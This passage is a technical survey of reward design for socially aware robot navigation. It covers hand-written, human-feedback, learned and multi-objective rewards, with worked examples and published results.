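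An invented example shows how one reward can teach both habits. Suppose cutting in front gets the robot to its goal in 28 steps, while waiting takes 32. The discount factor is 0.99, and a collision would happen at step 14. If $p$ is the chance of a collision, the returns are

$$G_{\text{cut}}=(1-p)\,0.99^{28}-0.25\,p\,(0.99^{14})\approx 0.755-0.972\,p$$

$$G_{\text{wait}}=0.99^{32}\approx 0.725$$

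Cutting in front of a pedestrian earns the robot more reward than waiting when the chance of a collision is below about 3%. Pedestrians who step aside keep the chance below that level, so the robot learns to make them step aside. Once they stop stepping aside, the robot learns to wait.

The rover may look more polite after this training, but the reward has no term for politeness and doesn't penalise making a nurse slow down, as long as the gap stays above 0.2 m. If the rover kept learning among people who always gave way, it could start cutting in front of them again. A designer who wants the rover to wait whether or not people give way has to include that in the reward.

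The choice of pedestrians for training therefore matters as much as the numbers in the reward formula. People who ignore the robot completely are also an extreme case, and a robot that has adapted to them may wait longer than necessary in a corridor where most people make some room.

### A bumper, a camera and two hours of practice

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, trained a small indoor robot from recorded data, so it received no live reward as it drove. Their training objective combined reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles and moving smoothly with two social terms. One penalised coming within 0.45 m of a person, plus the robot's own radius. The other penalised disturbing the person's path:

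$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat h^{\text{stop}}_{i}-\hat h_{i}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is where a learned model predicts the person will be $i$ steps from now if the robot carries out its plan, and $\hat h^{\text{stop}}_i$ is where it predicts they will be if the robot stops. The penalty is zero if the robot's plan doesn't change the person's predicted path.

To train the model, the team needed examples of people reacting to a robot, so they had robots drive themselves around five office environments. For half of the data, the robots deliberately approached people. The dataset, HuRoN, covers 75 hours, 58.7 km and more than 4,000 interactions. *Tiresias* (2026), a paper on models that predict what a robot will see, still uses it.

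The team compared three policies over 15 runs each. The full version reached its goal every time and hit a pedestrian once. Without the two social terms, the robot hit pedestrians 20 times. With the social terms but without the data collected while the robot deliberately got in people's way, it hit them 8 times and reached its goal in only two-thirds of runs. Seventeen people also rated the full version highest on all four questions.

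Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SELFI*, then let the robot go on learning as it drove, with a much shorter reward:

$$r = \text{progress} - 0.3\,[\text{bumper hit}] - 0.3\,[\text{rough floor}] - 0.1\,[\text{person within 1 m}]$$

Each bracket is 1 when its event happens and 0 otherwise. The rough-floor penalty applies only when the bumper isn't hit. A motion sensor detects rough floor, and software estimates the distance to people from camera images. The team didn't tune the three penalties.

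This looks more like the pattern that Akalin and Loutfi describe, since the new reward uses a single distance threshold instead of a model of people's reactions. But the new reward corrected the old one without replacing it. The robot chose actions by adding the old score to a learned estimate of what that score missed.

The robot practised for at most two hours in each of three busy parts of a building. The table gives averages per lap over 15 test laps.

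| What the robot learned from | Time too near people | Hit people | Hit small objects | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old objective only | 18.0 s | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Old objective plus short reward | 8.0 s | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| Short reward, fixed policy plus correction | 28.7 s | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.07 |

Adding the short reward more than halved the time the robot spent too near people. Hirose and colleagues attribute the fall in collisions to the bumper, because the old objective inferred collisions from estimated positions, which are less accurate than the bumper.

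The last row is a reason not to credit the reward alone. That robot used the same short reward with a residual method, the general approach Nagahisa and colleagues chose, but did worse than the robot that never received the short reward. The fixed part of its method seems to have been a simpler policy that only headed for the goal, which may explain some of the difference.

The test pedestrians walked agreed paths to keep the comparison fair. In a separate study, twelve people moved freely around the robot and answered nine questions about it. The version with the short reward did better overall, but the advantage was statistically significant on only four questions.

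The two hours of practice also don't include the 50 hours of driving the team collected in one of the three areas while looking for good settings. The balance between the old objective and the learned part was hard to predict, so they had to find it by trial and error on physical robots.

The formula may also reward the robot for pushing against obstacles, because the progress term uses the commanded speed whether or not the robot moves. Suppose the robot pushes against a chair at a commanded 0.5 m/s with its next waypoint 1 m straight ahead. It earns 0.5 for progress and loses 0.3 for contact, a net gain of 0.2 per step. The team reports no such behaviour, and the old objective also penalised collisions. A designer who copied only the short reward would not have that additional penalty.

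### When a person takes over

A robot under test often has a supervisor who takes control before something goes wrong, which engineers call a disengagement. Unlike the feedback in the previous section, which people gave specifically to teach the robot, this signal comes from safety supervision that the team needs anyway.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used disengagements to teach a robot to drive along pavements. The supervisor took over when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do one of these. In six hours the team covered 17.4 km and recorded 1,926 disengagements, about one every 9 m.

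A neural network learned to predict the chance of a disengagement at each step from the camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot then chose the plan with the lowest total of these predicted chances. On 2.3 km of pavement that was not in its training data, it averaged 87.5 m between disengagements, compared with 13.4 m for a robot that imitated the recorded driving.

The team also tested a standard reinforcement-learning method that received −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise, and it averaged only 2.0 m. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild that method and train it on recorded data, without the fresh exploration it normally relies on, so the result doesn't prove that a −1 reward can't work. It does show that a sparse signal that is useful with one learning method can be nearly useless with another.

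More data helped further. After the robot drove 1.3 km of new pavement and learned from it, its average distance between disengagements on the same stretch more than doubled, from 101.2 m to 218.3 m. These averages reflect roughly 13 disengagements before and 6 after, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The team also tested the robot on the same route it had practised on.

None of the three triggers concerned comfort. A robot that followed a pedestrian too closely would not have caused a disengagement unless it was also about to hit something. A hospital could add a fourth trigger, such as having the supervisor take over whenever a nurse has to step aside, but someone would have to watch the robot all day. Kahn and colleagues call constant monitoring tedious and costly, and suggest that the robot could learn when to ask for it.

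### How sensor errors change the reward

A physical robot has to estimate where people are, and errors in that estimate affect both its actions and the reward it receives. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* points out that reinforcement-learning methods often assume people's positions and speeds are known. It instead trains a policy on raw laser scans and an estimate of where people are.

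In the earlier example, with the nearness penalty doubled, the 8-second squeeze past the nurse had a return of 0.640 and the 10-second detour had a return of 0.669, so the robot took the detour. Those figures assume a perfect detector rather than one that misses, say, one person in ten.

If the detector misses the nurse on a random tenth of the steps, the expected nearness penalty falls by a tenth:

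$$G_{\text{close}}\approx 0.725-0.9\times 0.085\approx 0.649$$

The robot still goes around. The detector would have to miss the nurse on more than a third of the steps before squeezing past became the better choice. The designer could also compensate for random misses by making the penalty slightly larger.

The outcome is worse if the detector misses the same people every time, perhaps because a long coat hides their legs. The average return from squeezing past is still about 0.649:

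$$0.9\times 0.640+0.1\times 0.725\approx 0.649$$

But the penalty now fully protects only nine people in ten. The robot loses no reward for crowding the tenth, and a larger penalty won't help because it would still be multiplied by zero. The training log won't show the problem either, since it contains no record of that person.

The detector is more likely to miss someone in a crowd. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing each of five people, it detects all five only 59% of the time.

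False detections cause the opposite problem. Nagahisa and colleagues found that their detector often mistook stationary objects for pedestrians. If it mistakes a coat stand beside a doorway for a person, the robot loses reward each time it goes through and may learn to avoid the doorway. False detections that occur at random, regardless of how close the robot is to anyone, act like a small time penalty. Longer runs accumulate more of them, so the robot learns to hurry.

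Nagahisa and colleagues added a filter that removes stationary objects from the detections. Such a filter could also remove a nurse who is standing still to read a chart.

A robot can also fail to record contact. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) note that most mobile robots carry their laser scanner 10 to 20 cm above the floor. At that height the beam hits the shins and passes over the shoes, which extend 20 to 30 cm in front of the ankle. A robot can therefore be touching someone's toes while its laser measures a gap of 0.25 m, and the standard reward gives no penalty for that step.

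Their simulator models this blind spot. The simulated laser detects only legs, but the program checks for collisions against the shoes, so the robot can lose reward for hitting a foot that it can't detect. A physical robot that calculated its own reward from an ankle-height laser would never receive this penalty, so the simulated reward is more accurate in this respect. The simulator also adds random errors to the distances and corrupts 6% of the laser beams. The team then ran the trained policy on a physical TurtleBot 4 without further learning.

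A bumper detects some contacts that a laser misses, but only where the bumper is. It also registers a collision only after the robot has hit someone, so a robot whose reward relied on the bumper alone would have to learn through collisions. The nearness penalty is partly meant to give an earlier warning, but it depends on detecting people more than any other part of the reward does.

### How many systems reached a physical robot

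These problems don't arise in most navigation studies. Kabir and Mysorewala compare selected systems in three tables, one for each family of learning algorithm, and note whether each team tested only in simulation or also on a physical robot.

| Type of algorithm | Systems listed | Also tested on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | 25 | 8 |
| Policy-based | 18 | 7 |
| Actor-critic | 22 | 10 |
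| Total | 65 | 25 |

That makes 25 of 65 entries, or 38%. The share of separate studies is slightly higher because one reference is listed twice as simulation only.

These figures count only tests. The tables don't record how many of the 25 teams kept learning on the robot, or what reward those teams used. Some teams may have run only a frozen policy, which needs no reward.

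## Learning the reward from ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

Few designers can collect enough answers from passers-by to train a robot from scratch. A third approach is to gather judgements or demonstrations before training, or during pauses in it, and fit a reward model to them. The model, usually a neural network, then supplies the reward at every step, so a small amount of human input can guide a lot of training. In one system, ten people compared 1,500 pairs of short clips, and the resulting model scored the robot's movements throughout 10,000 training runs.

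### Working backwards from how people walk

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual order. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A common version, called maximum entropy, assumes that people usually choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones. The chance of choosing a path $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau')}}$$

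Here $f(\tau)$ lists features of the path, such as how long it takes and how many seconds it spends close to someone, and $w$ holds a weight for each feature. Training adjusts the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\left(\bar f_{\text{people}}-\mathbb{E}_w[f]\right)$$

where $\bar f_{\text{people}}$ is the average of the features over the recorded paths, $\mathbb{E}_w[f]$ is the average the current weights predict, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the predicted paths spend more time near others than the recorded ones did, the update lowers the weight on nearness.

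An invented example shows what the recordings can reveal. A nurse is standing in a corridor, and pedestrians can squeeze past, spending one second too close, or take a detour that lasts two seconds longer. Out of 100 pedestrians, 80 take the detour. If $w_n$ is the cost of a second too close and $w_t$ the cost of a second of walking, then

$$w_n-2w_t=\ln\frac{80}{20}\approx 1.39$$

Many pairs of costs fit this equation, so one corridor isn't enough. In a second corridor the detour lasts four seconds longer, and only 40 people take it:

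$$w_n-4w_t=\ln\frac{40}{60}\approx -0.41$$

Together the equations give $w_t\approx 0.90$ and $w_n\approx 3.18$, so the reward penalises a second spent too close as much as about 3.5 seconds of walking. The designer has inferred this ratio from people's behaviour instead of guessing it.

Real scenes contain far more than two paths, and after every update the learner has to work out what its current weights predict. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) reduces this work by storing and reusing past experience. The method needs only recordings of where people walked. Baghi and Dudek report that it outperformed related methods on public pedestrian recordings, with less training time and fewer samples.

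The designer still has to choose the features. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) argues that this only moves the designer's assumptions from the reward to the feature list. If the list contains distance and time but not surprise, no amount of data will produce a penalty for startling people. Deep versions, such as that in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), use a neural network for the reward, which reduces the need for a hand-picked list.

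Demonstrations also contain few mistakes. Wang, Wang and Min (2022) warn in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* that a robot that never sees a collision may learn to value comfort without safety. Pedestrians also demonstrate how a person walks among people, which is not necessarily how a robot should. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that people may give a robot more room than they give each other, so a robot that copies human spacing may come closer than people would like.

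### Choosing the better of two clips

Most people find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to give either a score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns such choices into a reward. It assumes that the chance of preferring clip $A$ to clip $B$ depends on their total rewards:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Suppose the robot moves aside early in clip $A$ and swerves late in clip $B$, and the current model gives them total rewards of 2.0 and 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that a rater will choose $A$ 77% of the time. Training minimises the loss $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The loss is 0.26 if the rater chooses $A$ and 1.46 if the rater chooses $B$, so a less likely choice changes the model more. Raters judge only whole clips, but over many comparisons the model can learn which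 steps affect their choices.

This formula uses only the difference between the two clips' rewards, so adding 0.1 to the reward for every step changes no prediction as long as the clips have the same number of steps. But it can change what the robot learns. If a run ends when the robot arrives, every extra step on the way earns another 0.1, which rewards the robot for taking longer. The designer has to settle this separately, for example by adding a hand-written reward for arriving.

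Wang and colleagues built a system called FAPL on this formula. Their ten raters were students or professionals in robotics, and each clip lasted about 15 seconds. Watching 1,500 pairs one clip at a time would take 12.5 hours, or 75 minutes per rater. To learn more from each comparison, the system selected pairs for which the model's predictions were least certain. The researchers also recorded 500 demonstrations by steering the simulated robot with a keyboard. These gave the raters examples of good behaviour for comparison, but the raters could still mark a demonstration as the worse clip.

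With 15 simulated people, the FAPL robot spent 4.8% of its time within 0.3 m of someone, compared with 25.1% for SARL, which learned from the standard reward. The FAPL robot also arrived sooner, in 34.1 seconds instead of 38.7. But SARL's reward ignores gaps above 0.2 m, so SARL was not trained to keep the 0.3 m distance used in the test. The two robots also had different networks and training methods.

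The researchers then had ten people share a large open space with a physical robot. Participants who had been within 0.6 m of it for more than two seconds found the FAPL version clearly more comfortable. The others tended to give every version a middling score. In interviews, one participant complained that the SARL version kept stopping suddenly. To protect the hardware, the researchers had added a rule that halted the robot whenever its policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees, and this rule may have caused some of those stops.

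*NaviSTAR* (2023) used the same kind of training with 5,000 comparisons from more than ten supervisors. Eight people then rated four robots for comfort and naturalness on a combined scale from 20 to 100.

| Network | Hand-written reward | Reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Older network (SRNN) | 80 | 89 |
| New network | 86 | 93 |

The learned reward performed better with both networks. But the robots with learned rewards also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, which may account for some of the gain. Eight people are also too few to measure differences of this size well.

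Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *SPLC*. They trained robots on one fixed set of simulated recordings, using three training methods and several rewards. The table shows how many of 500 test runs reached the goal.

| Training method | Hand-written reward | Labels from people | Labels from written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
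| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

Human labels made almost no difference with IQL, helped greatly with CQL and hurt with TD3BC. With TD3BC, the robot hit people in 7.0% of runs, compared with 13.0% for the hand-written reward, but it ran out of time in 30.8%. A designer can't assume that a learned reward will work equally well with any training method. These figures also only measure whether the robot arrived, so they leave out people's comfort.

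The last column describes Chen and colleagues' own system, in which written rules replace the raters. A clip without a collision is preferred to a clip with one. Otherwise, the clip with more progress towards the goal is preferred, and time spent too close to people changes only the strength of that preference. Their formula gives the clip with more progress at least 62% of the preference, even if it is only a centimetre ahead and the robot spent the whole clip too close to someone. The system avoids the cost and inconsistency of human raters, but its reward is still learned from comparisons that follow a designer's formula.

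### Ranking 25 movements at once

For *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on what a robot should do in real scenes. They labelled about 107,000 camera frames from recordings of people driving robots around a university campus. They added 33,000 frames of their own, including frames from about 100 short runs that they stopped just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

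For each frame, an annotator answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. The annotator could carry the answers forward until the scene changed. The system combined the answers with the driver's choice to rank 25 combinations of speed and turning rate.

The Plackett-Luce formula extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings:

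$$P(a_1\succ a_2\succ\dots\succ a_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{R(a_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{R(a_k)}}$$

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best movement, then the best of those left, and so on. If three movements have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the highest-reward movement first with probability 0.665 and then the next highest with probability 0.731, so the probability of the expected order is 0.49. Ranking 25 movements replaces 300 pairwise comparisons.

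Seneviratne and colleagues tested the result on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot, with ten runs in each of three places. The table shows how many runs reached the goal without a collision.

| System | Outdoors with a crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, IQL | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 of 30 |
| Hand-written reward, IQL | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 30 |
| Learned reward, TD3-BC | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 of 30 |
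| Hand-written reward, TD3-BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Classical planner, no learning | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 of 30 |

The learned reward did much better than the hand-written one with both training methods. Part of the advantage may come from the sensors, since the hand-written reward relied on a laser scanner, which often misses glass, while the learned one used camera images. The classical planner also relied on a laser, and it did as well as the best learned policy outdoors and slightly better in low light.

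HALO's reward is also only partly learned. The learned model replaces the obstacle penalty, but the designer still writes the terms for distance and direction to the goal. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view. Seneviratne and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed a human driver's path but didn't ask the pedestrians how it felt to meet the robot.

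### Predicting a score

If people give each run a score, the reward model can learn by regression. It makes its predictions $\hat R(\tau_i)$ as close as possible to the scores $y_i$ by minimising the mean squared error:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat R(\tau_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

*SocNavGym* uses the SNGNN-v2 network, which was trained on people's opinions of how much a robot disturbs those around it. The network scores each moment from 0 (extreme disturbance) to 1 (none), and the reward subtracts a penalty that grows as the score falls. Unlike a distance penalty, the score can reflect whether two people are talking or someone is looking at a laptop.

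The researchers trained the same type of network with this reward and with a conventional distance penalty, then ran 100 tests in each of three simulated rooms. The arrows show the change from the distance penalty to the learned score.

| Room | Ran out of time | Hit a person | Hit anything | Average closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% → 26% | 2% → 2% | 9% → 6% | 2.56 → 2.53 m |
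| Seven people | 50% → 8% | 0% → 6% | 2% → 12% | 1.46 → 1.92 m |
| Seven people, with groups forming and dispersing | 53% → 4% | 1% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 1.38 → 1.74 m |

In the crowded rooms, the robot using the learned score arrived on time more often and kept further from people on average than the robot using the distance penalty. In one of those rooms, it also hit people in 6 of 100 runs, compared with none for the distance penalty, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100. The distance penalty was a weak baseline because its robot ran out of time in half of the crowded runs.

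The researchers' main evidence for better social behaviour is total discomfort, which improved from −22.4 to −5.4 in the hardest room. But no people judged the result. SNGNN-v2 calculated the total, and one of the two robots had been trained to improve it. The total also appears to add up over a run, which penalises a robot that takes longer.

Scoring single moments misses behaviour that becomes unpleasant only over time. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, therefore built SN26, a metric that scores entire runs. They collected 4,427 trajectories, 182 from real robots and 4,245 from simulators. Simulation let them include dangerous driving that they couldn't ethically stage with people.

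Raters watched a top-down view of each run and moved a slider between 0 ("extremely bad") and 1 ("extremely good"). They also read a short description of the robot's task. A language model turned each description into numbers for qualities such as urgency and risk.

The 49 raters scored 6,481 runs. The researchers kept only those who had answered all 15 control questions, then removed 8 people for contradicting themselves and 6 for straying too far from the average opinion. That left 22 raters and 4,402 scored trajectories. (Two people presumably failed both checks.)

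On 211 held-out runs, SN26's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.0457 and were off by 0.160 on average. On the control runs, which many people had rated, the predictions were off from the average rating by only 0.053. Much of the 0.160 error therefore probably reflects differences between raters.

The researchers also measured how closely SN26 and the usual hand-written metrics tracked the human scores, using a correlation between −1 and 1.

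| Metric | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.80 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.01 |

Minimum distance tracks the scores better than its last place suggests. Its correlation rose to 0.40 when the researchers compared only the order of the runs, so greater distance did go with better scores, though not linearly. The comparison also favours SN26, because its input includes most of the measurements it is compared with. A fairer test would compare SN26 with a simple weighted sum of the same measurements.

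Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues did not train a robot on SN26. A designer who did would get a score only at the end of each run, with no indication of which of several hundred steps the robot should change.

### Copying people without a reward

A designer who distrusts every formula, including a learned one, can skip the reward. In imitation learning, a person drives the robot, and a network learns to choose the driver's action $a$ in each state $s$. In the simplest form, called behaviour cloning, it minimises

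$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Nothing in this loss describes comfort or distance. Whatever the driver knows about passing people has to come through in the driving.

In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) collected 11 hours of driving on a busy university campus, often between classes, with 5 to 30 people around the robot. Plain behaviour cloning on this data reached the goal in 27.8% of 108 simulated runs. A better training recipe on the same data raised this to 98.1% and cut collisions per metre from 0.06 to 0.01.

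A network that copies drivers by predicting a single turning rate with least squares will learn the average of what they did. If half of the drivers steer left around a nurse and half steer right, it will learn to go straight at the nurse. One of Han and colleagues' changes is to have the network first choose between left, straight and right, and then choose an exact rate within that range.

They also double the data by mirroring every recording, and they have the network predict three actions at a time. At intervals during training, they shift its weights 30% of the way towards those of a random network, which seems to keep it able to learn. If drivers on campus kept to the right, the mirrored copies teach the robot that keeping left is equally normal, a social drawback that the success rate doesn't measure.

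Only part of the 11 hours of data reflects the driver's judgement. The robot followed a planned path by itself unless the driver took over, and it was driving itself in 73% of the recorded steps. The 98.1% also comes from encounters with simulated pedestrians, so it shows that the robot can get past people without hitting them, but not that people like how it does so.

Copying a driver's demonstrations avoids a risk that comes with every kind of reward, which is that the robot will raise its score by exploiting a loophole. But the robot then has little guidance in situations the driver never encountered.

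### Vision-language models as judges and guides

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It could replace some of the raters because it has already learned a lot about human situations. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) cites earlier work that used such models as ready-made reward models and used them to score possible robot movements. Seneviratne and colleagues refer to another system in which a vision-language model, instead of people, compares pairs of clips.

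Recent navigation systems have been slower to adopt this idea for the reward itself. *SocialNav* (2025) still uses hand-written reward rules and suggests vision-language models as a promising next step. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025) trains a small vision-language model to choose socially acceptable actions by rewarding answers close in meaning to a reference answer. This worked better than rewarding character-by-character similarity. The reward is based on the text of an answer, so it doesn't measure whether the resulting movement would feel abrupt.

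Other systems let the model guide the robot directly. In *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary learned policy drives the robot until it has spent too much of its recent time close to people. A vision-language model then takes over and plans the next eight actions. The table shows results from one of two simulated benchmarks.

| System | Reached goal | Hit a person |
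|---|---|---|
| Falcon, the ordinary policy alone | 56.3% | 41.2% |
| NavThinker, the best earlier system | 59.5% | 39.1% |
| With the vision-language model, simulation paused while it answers | 62.1% | 34.5% |
| With the vision-language model, realistic timing | 56.9% | 40.2% |

The gain depends on pausing the simulation for each answer, which took about 2.4 seconds. In that time, a nurse walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.4 m. With realistic timing, the combined system did about as well as the ordinary policy alone. Even with the simulation paused, it beat NavThinker's success rate at only one of the five trigger settings that Ahmadi and colleagues tried. On the other benchmark, it reached the goal in 70.4% of runs, compared with 51.7% for the ordinary policy, but that result presumably also relied on pausing.

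Slow answers matter less when the vision-language model is used as a judge, because a simulator can be paused. At 2.4 seconds per answer, scoring a million training steps would take about 28 days, while labelling 2,000 comparisons would take about 80 minutes. It therefore makes more sense to have the model label clips and then train a small, fast reward model on the labels. The designer would still have to check those labels against the judgements of people a robot has actually passed.

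### Whose judgement the model learns

A person watching from above doesn't hear the motor or feel the robot coming up behind them. *Point of View* found that ratings of identical paths changed with the viewer's position. The FAPL trial suggests that even being in the room isn't enough to judge comfort, since participants who stayed away from the robot hardly distinguished between versions on comfort. SN26 predicts what viewers think of a run, but how well that matches the comfort of the person being passed has not yet been measured.

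Raters also get tired, misunderstand the task and disagree. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) describes a study of language tasks in which paid raters agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on a small sample.

A reward model turns such disagreement into a single number. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a robot that moves aside early and 30% prefer one that keeps its line. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. It would fit the same difference if every rater were unsure and chose the early move 70% of the time. A robot that maximises this reward moves aside early for everyone, including the 30% who prefer that it keep its line.

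Cleaning the data can make this worse. Removing raters who contradict themselves is reasonable, but SN26's second filter removed people for differing from the average. Someone who consistently wants more room than most would look like a bad rater under that filter. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which a model learned better when it accounted for variation between raters.

Information about the situation can explain some of the disagreement. In SN26, a robot looking for a fire extinguisher gets a score near zero if it moves very slowly, while a robot carrying a deadly virus loses more points for moving fast. Overall, though, the situation descriptions had little effect on accuracy. Removing the numbers for urgency raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing collisions raised it to 0.190. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute this partly to inconsistent numbers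 from the language model.

### Movements that the model overrates

Wang and colleagues argue that learning the reward from people avoids the loopholes of hand-written formulas, but they don't test this. A learned reward also has errors, and training favours movements that it scores too highly.

For example, suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 movements that people would like equally, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.07, about the size of SN26's error against average ratings. The movement with the highest score will then be overrated by about 0.23 on average, nearly a quarter of the scale. A policy in training can try far more than 1,000 movements. Many will look nothing like the clips people rated, so the model's errors on them may be larger.

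One defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the ratings. The robot receives their average score, often with a deduction where they disagree. If five models made independent errors, averaging them would cut the overrating in the example from 0.23 to about 0.10. In practice the models share much of their data, so they repeat some of the same mistakes. If all the raters missed a problem because they were watching from above, none of the five models will learn to penalise it.

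Another defence is to keep the robot close to behaviour that people have already judged. Training methods such as IQL, which HALO used, learn from recorded actions and avoid giving credit for unrecorded ones. This gives the robot fewer ways to exploit the reward, but also makes it harder to find a better way past the nurse.

Collecting new ratings during training addresses the problem more directly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual cycle: the robot trains for a while, people compare samples of its new behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers before training resumes. Raters can then mark down any movement that scores well but looks wrong. FAPL follows a similar cycle and recalculates the reward for all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. SocNavGym trains its robots on a fixed reward model, so nothing corrects the model's mistakes if a robot learns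 to exploit them.

Fresh ratings also help when people's preferences change. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) note that a learned reward typically needs retraining after such a change. They avoid this by turning requests in ordinary language into preference weights for a policy that has already learned to follow such weights.

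## Keeping several objectives separate instead of adding them up

Sethuraman and colleagues can change how their robot behaves without retraining it because they kept its objectives separate during training. Such a robot learns from a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each objective, such as efficiency and comfort. *Scalarisation* combines the list into one number, usually through a weighted sum in which *preference weights* set how much each objective counts. A hand-written reward with several terms is also a weighted sum, but its designer fixes the weights before training and the robot never receives the separate numbers.

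### A policy that no weights can select

Suppose a hospital robot passes a nurse while carrying medicine to a patient. The designer scores each of three policies from 0 to 10 for efficiency and for the nurse's comfort.

| Policy | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Rush past the nurse | 10 | 0 |
| Share the corridor | 4 | 4 |
| Wait until the nurse has gone | 0 | 10 |

Switching between any two of these policies raises one score and lowers the other. All three therefore lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

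If efficiency has weight $w$ and comfort has weight $1-w$, the weighted sums are

$$S_{\text{rush}}=10w \qquad S_{\text{share}}=4w+4(1-w)=4 \qquad S_{\text{wait}}=10(1-w)$$

One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so either rushing or waiting scores at least 5. Sharing scores 4 whatever the weights are, so it never has the highest weighted sum. If a designer gradually raises $w$, the robot switches from waiting to rushing at $w = 0.5$.

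If sharing scored (6, 6), any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. At (4, 4), it lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line joining the other two policies. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours solutions in such a dent. *gTLO* (2022), which presents a non-linear alternative, calls linear weighting incomplete for the same reason.

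### Good averages made of bad encounters

The designer could also have the robot toss a coin before each delivery to decide whether to rush or wait. Over many deliveries this averages (5, 5), which looks better than sharing on both objectives. But every encounter is bad for someone, because either the nurse has to jump aside or the patient gets the medicine late.

Whether the coin toss counts as an improvement depends on when the designer combines the scores. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of returns from one encounter and $u$ a utility function that turns it into one number. The two main options are

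$$u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right) \quad\text{(scalarised expected return)} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right] \quad\text{(expected scalarised return)}$$

Suppose the hospital judges the robot by the lower of its two scores.

| When the hospital takes the lower score | Share | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| After averaging over all encounters | 4 | 5 |
| In each encounter, before averaging | 4 | 0 |

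The order makes no difference to a weighted sum, which is one reason the problem is easy to miss. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has a combined score of zero in every episode.

Averaging first makes some sense for a nurse who meets the robot fifty times a week, but little for a visitor who meets it once. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average.

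Judging each encounter separately makes learning harder. Most methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and the value of everything after it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that this split doesn't hold when the utility is non-linear. For example, if the utility is the lower of two scores, a robot that earns (4, 0) in the first half of an encounter and (0, 4) in the second has a utility of 0 in each half but 4 overall. The robot therefore has to remember what it has earned so far.

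*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third option, applying the utility at every time step. This keeps the Bellman equation but treats each moment as a separate trade-off. A robot that pauses to let a nurse through a doorway makes no progress, so its lower score would be 0 at each step of the pause, even if the delay hardly matters to the patient.

### Is one number enough?

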